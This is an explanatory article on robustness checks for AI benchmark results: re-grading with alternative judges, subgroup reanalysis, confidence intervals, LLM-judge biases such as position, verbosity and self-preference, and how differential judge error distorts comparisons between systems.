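# Robustness checks for benchmark conclusions: subgroup reanalysis and alternative graders

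## What a benchmark result depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure AI systems. Each system answers every item, a grader scores the answers, and the average score becomes the published result. If one model scores 75% on a mathematics benchmark and another scores 65%, readers conclude that the first is better at mathematics, and people use such comparisons to choose between models.

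Every benchmark result depends on which items count and on who or what grades the answers, though these decisions are rarely reported next to the result. A robustness check repeats the calculation with one of them changed, to see whether the conclusion still holds. The checks that take the least work reuse the systems' saved answers. An analyst can give those answers to another grader (re-grading), or can recompute the result within groups of items or with the groups weighted differently (subgroup reanalysis).

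### From item to effect

An invented benchmark has 100 short science problems. One item asks for the mass of a sample, and the answer key gives 96.1 grams. System A works through a calculation and ends with "about 96 g". That stored text is the output. A grader turns it into an item score, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A lenient grader would pass this output, but one that requires the decimal place would fail it. A's 100 item scores average 75%, and System B averages 65% on the same items. The effect is the difference between the averages, 10 points in A's favour. The claim based on that effect is that A is better at science problems.

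For agents, meaning AI systems that use tools over many steps, the evaluator must also choose what to grade. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript (the full record of an attempt) from the outcome (the state of the environment when the attempt ends). If an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation, a grader that reads only the transcript could miss the failure.

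Graders can be code, people or language models. Code, such as a string match or a suite of software tests, is fast and repeatable, but it tends to fail valid answers that come in a form its author did not expect. People are the usual standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive. Language models that grade outputs, called LLM judges, came into use because chat assistants give free-form answers that no answer key could match. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then among the strongest models, with human preferences between pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result did much to make LLM judges a common research tool.

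*Scoring Policy*, a page of software documentation from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the grader "the measurement instrument". *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) traces a reported score to the judge model, its prompt, its decoding settings (which control how randomly it picks words), the parser that extracts a verdict from its text, and any rule for combining several verdicts. Changing any of these makes a different grader.

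Some benchmarks report something other than an average. The research nonprofit METR reports a 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the length of task that a system completes half the time, where length is the time a human expert typically needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as about 4 minutes. This figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve of success against task length for each system, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the result depends on the choice of tasks and the grading of each attempt, just as an average does.

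### Which link each check changes

| Check | Items and their weights | Outputs | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grading | same | same | changed |
| Subgroup reanalysis | changed | same | same |
| New run | same | changed | same |

Re-grading is easy when the evaluator has kept the outputs. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, stores each run in a log, and the institute's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command that applies a different scorer to an existing log without generating the answers again. One example grades the same log with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. By default, Inspect adds the new scores alongside the old ones, so an analyst can easily find the items on which two graders disagree.

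Subgroup reanalysis leaves every item score unchanged. Suppose 70 of the invented items are physics and 30 are chemistry, and A leads by 20 points on physics but trails by 13 on chemistry. A's 10-point overall lead then depends partly on the share of physics items chosen for the benchmark.

A benchmark result also depends on the particular run. Language models sample their words, so the same system can pass an item in one run and fail it in the next. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Detecting this variation requires a new run, because re-grading and subgroup reanalysis both reuse the existing outputs.

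Keeping the links separate helps explain why a score changed. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the score was 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). Because the new scaffold changed the outputs and the repairs changed the grading, the two totals don't show how many of the 53 points came from the grader. Re-grading the original outputs with the repaired grader would have isolated that part.

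### Four kinds of conclusion

Suppose now that a stricter grader reads the same stored outputs and passes only those with both sound working and the right final answer. The example also includes a third system, C, to make a ranking.

| | Original grader | Stricter grader |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 75% | 58% |
| System B | 65% | 52% |
| System C | 50% | 40% |
| A minus B | 10 points | 6 points |
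| Ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C |

Whether the result held up depends on which conclusion a reader drew from it. The absolute scores did not hold up. A buyer who required 70% would have accepted A under the original grader but would reject it under the stricter one. The ranking of A and B did not change, but the gap between them shrank from ten points to six. If the stricter grader only turned passes into fails, it changed the verdict on 40 of the 300 answers.

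If a change of grader turns every system's average *m* into roughly *a* + *bm*, with *b* positive, the absolute scores change and each difference between systems is multiplied by about *b*, but the ranking usually stays the same. The ranking can change when the grader treats the systems unequally (differential judge error), or when two systems were so close that a small departure from the formula swaps them.

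Real re-gradings can look much like the invented one. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the outputs, the judge model and the criteria fixed, and changed only the range of numbers from which the judge picked its score. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding prompts, switching from a 0-to-5 scale to an odd range of 0.74 to 1.48 lowered the scores of eight systems by an average of 9.8 points, with both scales converted to 0–100. The eight systems stayed in the same order, but weaker ones generally lost more. The top system fell from 96.4 to 89.2 and the bottom one from 42.3 to 30.0, so the gap between them grew by about five points. In *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about compilers, a second judge graded the same 900 responses from nine models and gave each model between 1.21 and 6.67 points more. Broad comparisons were steadier than the scores,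 but the increases were uneven enough that one pair of models moved more than five points relative to each other. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that absolute scores would probably fluctuate more than pairwise comparisons if the judge model changed.

Two judges can rank chatbots in the same order and still disagree about how each chatbot's behavior changes between conditions. The clearest case is *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures whether chatbots encourage a user's emotional attachment to them. A language model plays the user, who either escalates the attachment over the conversation or, in a control condition, does not. Two judges scored the same 800 conversations and ranked the eight chatbots identically. But they led to opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons between escalating and control conversations with the same chatbot, and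 in seven of those the effects went in opposite directions. Singh and colleagues attribute this to how the judges used the low end of the rating scale. The choice of judge therefore didn't affect which chatbot ranked worst, but it could change the conclusion about whether escalation made a particular chatbot worse.

Two graders can give the same average score and still disagree on individual outputs. If each passes 75 of A's 100 outputs, including ten that the other fails, they disagree on 20. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of Arena-Hard's judge, notes about its own results that similar totals do not show that the individual verdicts match. This may not matter much for a leaderboard, but it matters a great deal to anyone who uses the verdicts one at a time, for instance to pick out the faulty answers.

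### Confidence intervals and pairing

A benchmark's items are usually a sample of the questions it could have included, and a different sample would have produced a different score. Miller (2024) describes the standard way to measure this variation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. If one repeated the evaluation many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. System A's standard error is 4.4 points, so its interval runs from 66.5% to 83.5%.

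A and B answered the same items, but combining their two standard errors as the square root of the sum of their squares ignores this. That method gives the difference between them a standard error of 6.5 points and an interval from −2.7 to 22.7. The interval includes zero, so on this calculation A's lead could be luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses exams to show why shared items matter. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier, but that can't explain the gap if both students took the same exam.

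Pairing by item means subtracting B's score from A's on each item and working with the 100 differences. Suppose both systems pass the same 60 items and both fail another 20, which gives 80 zeros. A alone passes 15 (+1 each) and B alone passes 5 (−1 each). The average is still 10 points, but the standard error falls to 4.4 and the interval becomes 1.4 to 18.6, which excludes zero. Pairing only requires keeping the item scores. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 problems, Wang estimates that the smallest difference that would typically be significant is 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. If the evaluator also averages over repeated answers to each problem, it drops to between 2 and 4.

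Suppose that under the stricter grader, A alone passes 13 items and B alone passes 7. The same arithmetic gives A a lead of 6 points, with a paired interval from −2.7 to 14.7. A still ranks above B, but the interval includes zero, so the lead is no longer statistically significant.

The paired bootstrap estimates such an interval by resampling. A computer draws 100 items at random from the 100, with replacement, so some items appear twice and others not at all. It keeps A's and B's scores on each drawn item together, recomputes the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average, where the formula is enough, but it helps when the final figure is more complicated. METR uses a version of it for time horizons, resampling first families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts. Resampling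 by family matters because related items provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for the grouping.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar items. Some readers care only about benchmark accuracy. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from the choice of items, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

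### Agreement and accuracy of graders

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of grader. The simplest measure of that is how often two graders agree. The original grader and the stricter one agree on 83 of A's 100 outputs, with both passing 58 and both failing 25. Some agreement is expected by chance, since two graders who passed outputs at random, at rates of 75% and 58%, would agree 54% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.83 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

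Whether a kappa is good depends on the material. Yang and colleagues compared judges with the agreement among human annotators. On one dataset, the best judge's kappa was 0.620, higher than the 0.562 among humans. The same kappa would be poor on another dataset, PandaLM, where the best judge reached 0.753 and humans reached 0.920.

Kappa also leaves open which of two graders is right. To settle that, somebody has to establish the truth for at least some outputs. Say experts check all of A's and find 60 correct and 40 incorrect. The original grader passed 57 of the 60, a sensitivity of 95%, but failed only 22 of the 40, a specificity of 55%. The 18 wrong answers that it let through are why A scored 75%. The stricter grader passed 54 of the correct outputs and failed 36 of the incorrect ones, so both its rates are 90%, and its score of 58% is close to the true 60%. (Sensitivity plus specificity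 minus 1 is Youden's J, here 0.50 for the original grader and 0.80 for the stricter one.)

Adding more items would not have made the grader's leniency easier to detect. With 10,000 items in the same proportions, A's confidence interval would narrow to 74.2%–75.8%, but the true figure would still be 60%.

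## How accurate and unbiased LLM judges are

### Validating a judge

To validate an LLM judge, an evaluator runs it on outputs that already have trusted verdicts and compares its verdicts with those. The trusted verdicts usually come from people, though for mathematics or code they can come from an answer key or a test suite. Many judges read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, rather than scoring a single output. The accuracy of such a judge is the share of pairs on which its pick matches the trusted verdict, so random guessing scores about 50%.

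In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues validated eight judges on four datasets. Four were versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax M2. GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, from two other developers, served as reference judges in some of the tests.

| Dataset | Material | Best judge | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
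| LLMBar | 419 adversarial pairs | GLM-5.1, 90.0% | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM | 894 pairs from many domains | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 pairs with users' preferences | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 technical answers on a three-level scale | GLM-5.1, 68.0% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

No judge came first on all four datasets. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, agreed with people on 78% of the PandaLM pairs, about as often as the version 19 times its size. But it did no better than chance on LLMBar, where many pairs set a correct answer against one written to look more impressive. Validating it only on PandaLM would not have revealed this weakness. Evaluators therefore need to validate a judge on material like the outputs it will later grade.

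Even when a judge is tested on the right material, its average accuracy can hide which mistakes it makes. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Dev, Sloan and colleagues at the research organization RAND gave several judges 32 records of AI agents at work. They had edited 16 of the records to satisfy the grading rubric and 16 to violate it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded 26 of the 32 correctly (81%). But Opus passed five bad records and failed one good one, while Gemini passed two bad ones and failed four good ones, so Opus passed 63% of all the records and Gemini passed 44%. These records are too few to tell us much about the two models in general, but they show that two judges with the same accuracy can produce very different benchmark scores. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal the difference.

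### Severity

Educational researchers call a grader's overall strictness its severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it on 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. Twelve LLM judges scored every essay three times. On average, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 30 points more than the human reference score, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 189 points less. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the reference scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

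Correlation can't show whether a judge is consistently stricter or more lenient than human graders, because the calculation subtracts each grader's average before comparing how the scores vary. Suppose humans score three essays 500, 600 and 700, and a judge scores them 300, 400 and 500. The correlation is a perfect 1, but if the pass mark is 600, two of the essays should pass and the judge fails all three.

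Something similar happened in the audit. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the reference score but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores, and added it to the judge's scores. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. Although the correction fixed the judge's average, about a quarter of its pass/fail decisions still differed from the reference.

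The ENEM reference scores come from online essay-correction services, with no record of who graded which essay, so it is hard to say which judges were too strict in absolute terms. But the 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on the reference scores. Sunkavalli also used ASAP, a set of English-language school essays that two trained people had scored independently. The two people's averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the averages of 11 LLM judges spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders will naturally spread out more than two, but after an adjustment for this, the LLM judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the two people.

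A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the work, so an evaluator can't always correct for it by adding a constant. On two of the four ASAP essay sets, every judge was harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. The pattern was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth. If an AI benchmark's judge is harsher on strong answers, the best systems lose the most points and the gaps between systems shrink.

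An LLM judge that is too strict or too lenient may still measure the right property. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tried to distinguish such judges from ones that measure something else. They used a statistical model from exam research that estimates each output's underlying quality from the pattern of scores it received. When seven judges rated the coherence of summaries, the quality estimated from their scores rose steadily with the human ratings, although at different rates. The judges and the people seemed to be rating the same property on different scales. When the judges rated the visual quality of edited images, the estimates sometimes levelled off or fell as the human ratings rose. Adjusting the scale would not fix that, because the judges appear to have responded to different features of the images than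 people did.

### Halo

Many rubrics ask for several sub-scores, such as grammar, argument and structure. A grader who likes an essay overall may raise all of them, which is called the halo effect. High correlations between sub-scores don't prove a halo effect, since good writers tend to be good at several things at once. The usual test removes the part of each sub-score that can be explained by the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. If what remains is still correlated across sub-scores, that suggests a halo effect.

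In the comparison Sunkavalli had planned, the LLM judges showed more halo on the Portuguese essays than trained people did on the English ones, with average leftover correlations of 0.26 and 0.15. But the two groups had graded different essays with different rubrics. When the judges scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, they showed less halo than the people did. On one essay set the median judge had a leftover correlation of 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people, and on the other it had 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the second comparison was not in the original plan. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request roughly halved the halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six inexpensive judges.

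### Stress tests without new human labels

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers test judges on altered outputs instead. They check whether the verdict stays the same when the alteration shouldn't matter and changes when the alteration turns a good answer into a bad one.

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness is open-source software that automates this. Given a benchmark and a judge, it has a language model rewrite the outputs. Some rewrites change an output so that the opposite verdict becomes correct. Others change only the spacing and indentation, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter without changing its content. The software also submits exact copies to check whether the judge grades them the same way, and it can generate new answers meant to earn each score on a rating scale. For agents, it edits the record of the agent's actions, as in the example of the 32 records.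 People can review the altered items and reject bad ones.

Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, which test whether models give harmful answers, the judges gave the expected verdict 61% to 79% of the time on average. On PERSUADE, a set of student essays scored from 1 to 6, they did so only 37% to 53% of the time. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which counts a judge as wrong even if it gives a 4 instead of a 5. The cheapest judge, Llama 4 Maverick, had the highest average on both FORTRESS and HarmBench.

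Dev and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that changes in layout disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does. On PERSUADE, the judges gave the expected score to 60% of the paraphrased essays and 35% to 53% of those with altered layouts. But they did so for only 38% of the exact copies, so the layout may not have caused the errors. On FORTRESS, the judges handled the layout changes better than the paraphrases. Each of these tests also used only about ten original items, so the harness itself is more useful than these first results about the four judges.

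*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test suite that checks whether a judge's choices are consistent with each other. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order, which makes 30 verdicts per question. SAGE measures the share of pairs on which the two orders give conflicting verdicts. It also counts how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change for them all to fit one ranking, possibly with ties. No ranking fits if, for example, the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

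Feng and colleagues built an easy version, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard version, with six answers from one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of 13 judges, but its rate of conflicting pairs rose from 7% on the easy version to 25% on the hard one, and GPT-5-Chat's rose from 14% to 44%. Judges are therefore much less dependable when the answers are close in quality, as they often are when a benchmark compares the leading models. Having a judge write down its criteria once per question and then apply them to every pair reduced the conflicts by 16%.

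Among the 13 judges, those that contradicted themselves less also tended to make fewer errors on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself, so it would get a perfect score on SAGE.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, such as first in a pair. Yang and colleagues tested for it on LLMBar by swapping the two answers and checking whether the verdict changed. Qwen3-1.7B changed its choice on 32% of the pairs, and the four MiniMax releases changed theirs on 12% to 15%. The more accurate judges changed their choices less often (the correlation across the eight judges was −0.96), but every judge changed some.

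Some of these flips may be random, since a judge that finds two answers equally good could choose either one each time. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show that randomness can't be the whole explanation if verdicts conflict more than 50% of the time. If a judge chooses based on content alone, picking one answer with probability *p* in either order, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q* gives conflicting verdicts when it picks the same position both times. This has probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never less than 50%.

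In an experiment with judges from four families of older open-weight models, 55% of all pairs got conflicting verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Gemma 2 reached 79%, the rate expected from a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content. A rate of 12% to 15%, like that of the MiniMax judges, could come from randomness, position bias or both. To tell these apart, an evaluator can repeat the comparison in the same order and count how many verdicts change, or check whether the flips mostly favour one position.

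Newer judges seem to have less position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that it has almost disappeared from the 2026 language models tested. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, reports a position bias of 0.004 for Kimi K2.5. These results don't necessarily contradict the 12% to 15% that Yang and colleagues found, because LLMBar is deliberately difficult and their figure counts every flip, whatever its cause.

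Running each comparison in both orders is still an easy precaution. Evaluators usually count a pair with conflicting verdicts as a tie. This cancels out a preference for one position, but it also removes any real preference on that pair. For Gemma 2, that would have meant discarding the judge's verdicts on almost four-fifths of the pairs.

### Verbosity bias

Verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra words add nothing, is easy to overestimate. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. The winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. But a longer summary can also cover more of the article, so the judges may have had good reason for some of those choices.

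*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness with two comparisons. The first compares an answer with the same answer plus filler, and a good judge should not prefer the padded version. The second compares a complete answer with a truncated one, where the longer answer is better. Three of the five judges favoured the filler, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, but they still chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time. Claude tended to penalize the filler, with a bias score of −0.12, and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

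Evaluators who already have labelled pairs can run a simpler check for length bias, without rewriting anything. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) compares a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right with its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is right. A judge that is correct 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second has a length bias of 30 percentage points. Its overall accuracy could still be high, especially if the longer answer is usually right. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that accuracy against human preferences alone can hide differences in length bias, which it found in three of the four judges it examined but not in the fourth.

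Estimates of how much verbosity bias remains vary widely. When Yang and colleagues added a fixed piece of harmless padding, they measured a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. *Reliability without Validity* reports a bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges, but cautions that it used only one rubric and one way of measuring length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* still found the bias in all five of its 2026 language models. The tests differ too much to compare the numbers, and an evaluator can't assume that a new judge is free of the bias because it did well on someone else's test.

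### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. A model that rates its own answers above those of other models does not necessarily have this bias, because its answers may be better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its ratings of its own work and of other models' work, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's work among the best. After controlling for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad, the study found no remaining sign of self-preference.

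One solution is to compare the judge's score with a trusted measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score that a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a "gold" score, which stands for the answer's true quality. A positive difference counts as bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even this isn't enough. A model that answered a question wrongly probably finds the question hard, so when it acts as judge it may also have trouble recognizing the right answer, and may vote for its own wrong answer out of confusion. As a control, they show the same judge the same question and competing answer, but replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. They count as self-preference only the extra votes the judge gives its own wrong answer compared with the other model's.

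With the control, only about 10% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained across 37,448 comparisons, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.5% of the vote, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62%, 19 points more than it gave others' wrong answers. The remaining bias was concentrated in certain models and tasks, and was often larger in the bigger models.

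Judges may also favour other models from their own family, meaning the same developer and series. Awuni and colleagues measured this by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Answers from Qwen models received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the judges of the other three families, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was the same for answers from Yi models, which received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others.

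Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. With the corrected method, all four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The effect persisted when the researchers controlled for human judgments of quality. One possible cause is familiarity, since text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and accounting for this reduced the statistical effect by 61%. The experiment used models from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different for current ones.

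An average family preference of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps on many leaderboards. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular ranking of chatbots, the typical gap between adjacent models in the top ten was 1.1 points. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison is a good reason not to use a model from one competitor's family as the only judge.

### When human graders disagree

Most of these accuracy figures treat human verdicts as correct, but people often disagree. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers with graduate training in language technology agreed on only 66.5% of 400 pairs, so no judge could have matched both of them on the rest.

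A human ceiling is an estimate of how much agreement to reasonably expect. Yang and colleagues calculated it by leaving out one annotator at a time and comparing that person's labels with those of the others. The best judge fell well short of the human kappa on PandaLM but slightly exceeded it on the Judge's Verdict dataset. This doesn't show that the judge was more accurate than the people, because it may have followed the majority more closely than a typical annotator did, and the majority can be wrong. Once judges reach the ceiling, the labels are also too noisy to be much help in telling which judge is better.

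In the essay audit, correlations with the reference scores on the Brazilian essays were only 0.47 to 0.56, probably partly because the reference scores are inconsistent. Even two trained people scoring the English essays had a correlation of only 0.62 to 0.77 with each other, and the best LLM judge for each essay set reached 0.51 to 0.69.

People are especially inconsistent on close calls. When Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge a sample of SAGE's questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, the verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. The best LLM judges had fewer conflicts, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the students. A different student judged each order, so the students' figures include disagreements between people, while each LLM was compared only with itself.

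When there is no single correct grade, researchers can test whether an LLM judge is at least as good as another human grader. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) did this for answers to German law exams. Three legal experts graded each of 45 answers without knowing who or what had written it. On a 100-point scale, the highest and lowest of the three grades were 23.9 points apart on average. The main LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the experts' mean grade by 10.8 points on a typical answer, but its grades were almost the same as theirs on average.

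Nagl and colleagues then applied a replacement test, which checks, for each expert, whether the judge's grades are about as close to the other experts' grades as that expert's are. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the experts. On answers written by people, including some who had AI help, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against three of the five experts and passed. It failed on answers written entirely by language models, and the other five judges in the study also did worse on these. The samples were small, and with only five experts, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's 60% success rate ran from 15% to 95%. But AI benchmarks consist of answers written by models, so a judge that has been compared with people only on human writing still needs to be checked on model-written answers.

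## How judge error distorts a comparison, and what human labels can correct

A judge's sensitivity and specificity determine how far its scores are from the truth. Let *p* be a system's true pass rate, the share of its outputs that are truly correct. The judge passes most of the correct outputs and, by mistake, some of the incorrect ones:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

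For System A in the invented science benchmark, the original grader's sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 55% give 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.75, the reported score. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives a shorter form, in which *J* is Youden's J:

observed pass rate = (1 − specificity) + *J* × *p*

The measured score rises linearly with the true pass rate. Under the original grader, a system that got everything wrong would score 45%, and one that got everything right would score 95%. Judge error therefore raises the scores of weak systems and lowers those of strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which scores systems too high if their true pass rate is below 75% and too low if it is above.

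### Equal error on both systems

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two systems, the first term of the shorter formula cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

observed effect = *J* × true effect

The original grader has a J of 0.50, so A's observed lead of 10 points would mean a true lead of 20. As long as J is positive, the grader still ranks any number of systems in the right order.

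Even so, this kind of error makes real differences harder to detect, because it shrinks the effect while the sampling noise stays about the same. In an unpaired comparison on 100 items, a lead of 60% to 40% is 2.9 standard errors. With the original grader, the same lead appears as 75% to 65%, which is only 1.5 standard errors. Dividing the observed effect by J restores its size but widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so it doesn't recover the lost precision.

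In the invented example, at least one grader must have different error rates on A and B. If the original grader has the same error rates on both, B's score of 65% implies a true pass rate of 40%. If the stricter grader has 90% sensitivity and specificity on both, B's score of 52% implies a true pass rate of 52.5%. These assumptions can't both hold, because B has only one true pass rate.

### Differential error

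*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which differential error reverses a result. A company wants to know if a new version of its AI support agent resolves more customer tickets than the old one. The LLM judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The true pass rate rises from 63% to 65%, but the judge is 3 percentage points less sensitive to the new version's outputs, perhaps because their style is different.

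| Per 100 outputs | Old version | New version, same judge error | New version, 3 points less sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 63 | 65 | 65 |
| Correct and passed | 56.70 | 58.50 | 56.55 |
| Incorrect but passed | 1.85 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Observed pass rate | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Observed gain | | +1.70 | −0.25 |

With equal error, the judge would have reported a gain of 1.70 points, which is 0.85 times the true gain of 2.0. The loss of sensitivity costs the new version another 1.95 points, 3% of its 65 correct outputs, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline. The general formula is:

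observed effect = *J* × true effect + *p* × (sensitivity gap) − (1 − *p*) × (specificity gap)

Here *J* is the judge's J on the old version, *p* is the new version's true pass rate, and each gap is the judge's rate on the new version minus its rate on the old one. In the example, the terms are 1.70, −1.95 and 0.

The measured effect vanishes when the sensitivity gap is 1.70 / 0.65, or about 2.6 points. A judge that recognizes 90% of the old version's correct outputs and 87.4% of the new version's would show no difference. A specificity gap would have to be larger, about 4.9 points, to do the same, because only 35% of the new version's outputs are incorrect. Differential error can also exaggerate a gain. If the judge's sensitivity had been 3 points higher for the new version, the measured gain would have been 3.65 points. A judge's tendency to favor its own outputs is one possible source of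 such gaps.

Grading more items doesn't help, because it reduces random error but not the gap in sensitivity. Schultzberg works through an example with a true gain of 1.6 points, an old pass rate of 60%, and the same 3-point loss of sensitivity. With 1,000 tasks per version, the observed effect has the wrong sign 58% of the time. By the same arithmetic, with 100,000 tasks it would have the wrong sign about 99% of the time, with a confidence interval a tenth as wide.

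Sometimes an analyst doesn't know the gaps but can put a limit on their size. If neither gap exceeds 3 points in either direction, an observed effect of −0.25 is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points, so the judge's verdicts give almost no evidence about which version is better.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, looked for this problem in an experiment that measured how often six models made unsupported claims when asked about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions. The automatic scorer, which used fixed rules and sent ambiguous responses to an LLM judge, agreed with a reference rater on 92% of a balanced sample of 288 responses. But among the responses that the reference rater considered free of unsupported claims about the invented subject, the scorer wrongly flagged 3% in one condition and 33% in another.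 Those rates come from only 38 and 21 responses, and a test across all six conditions couldn't rule out equal rates.

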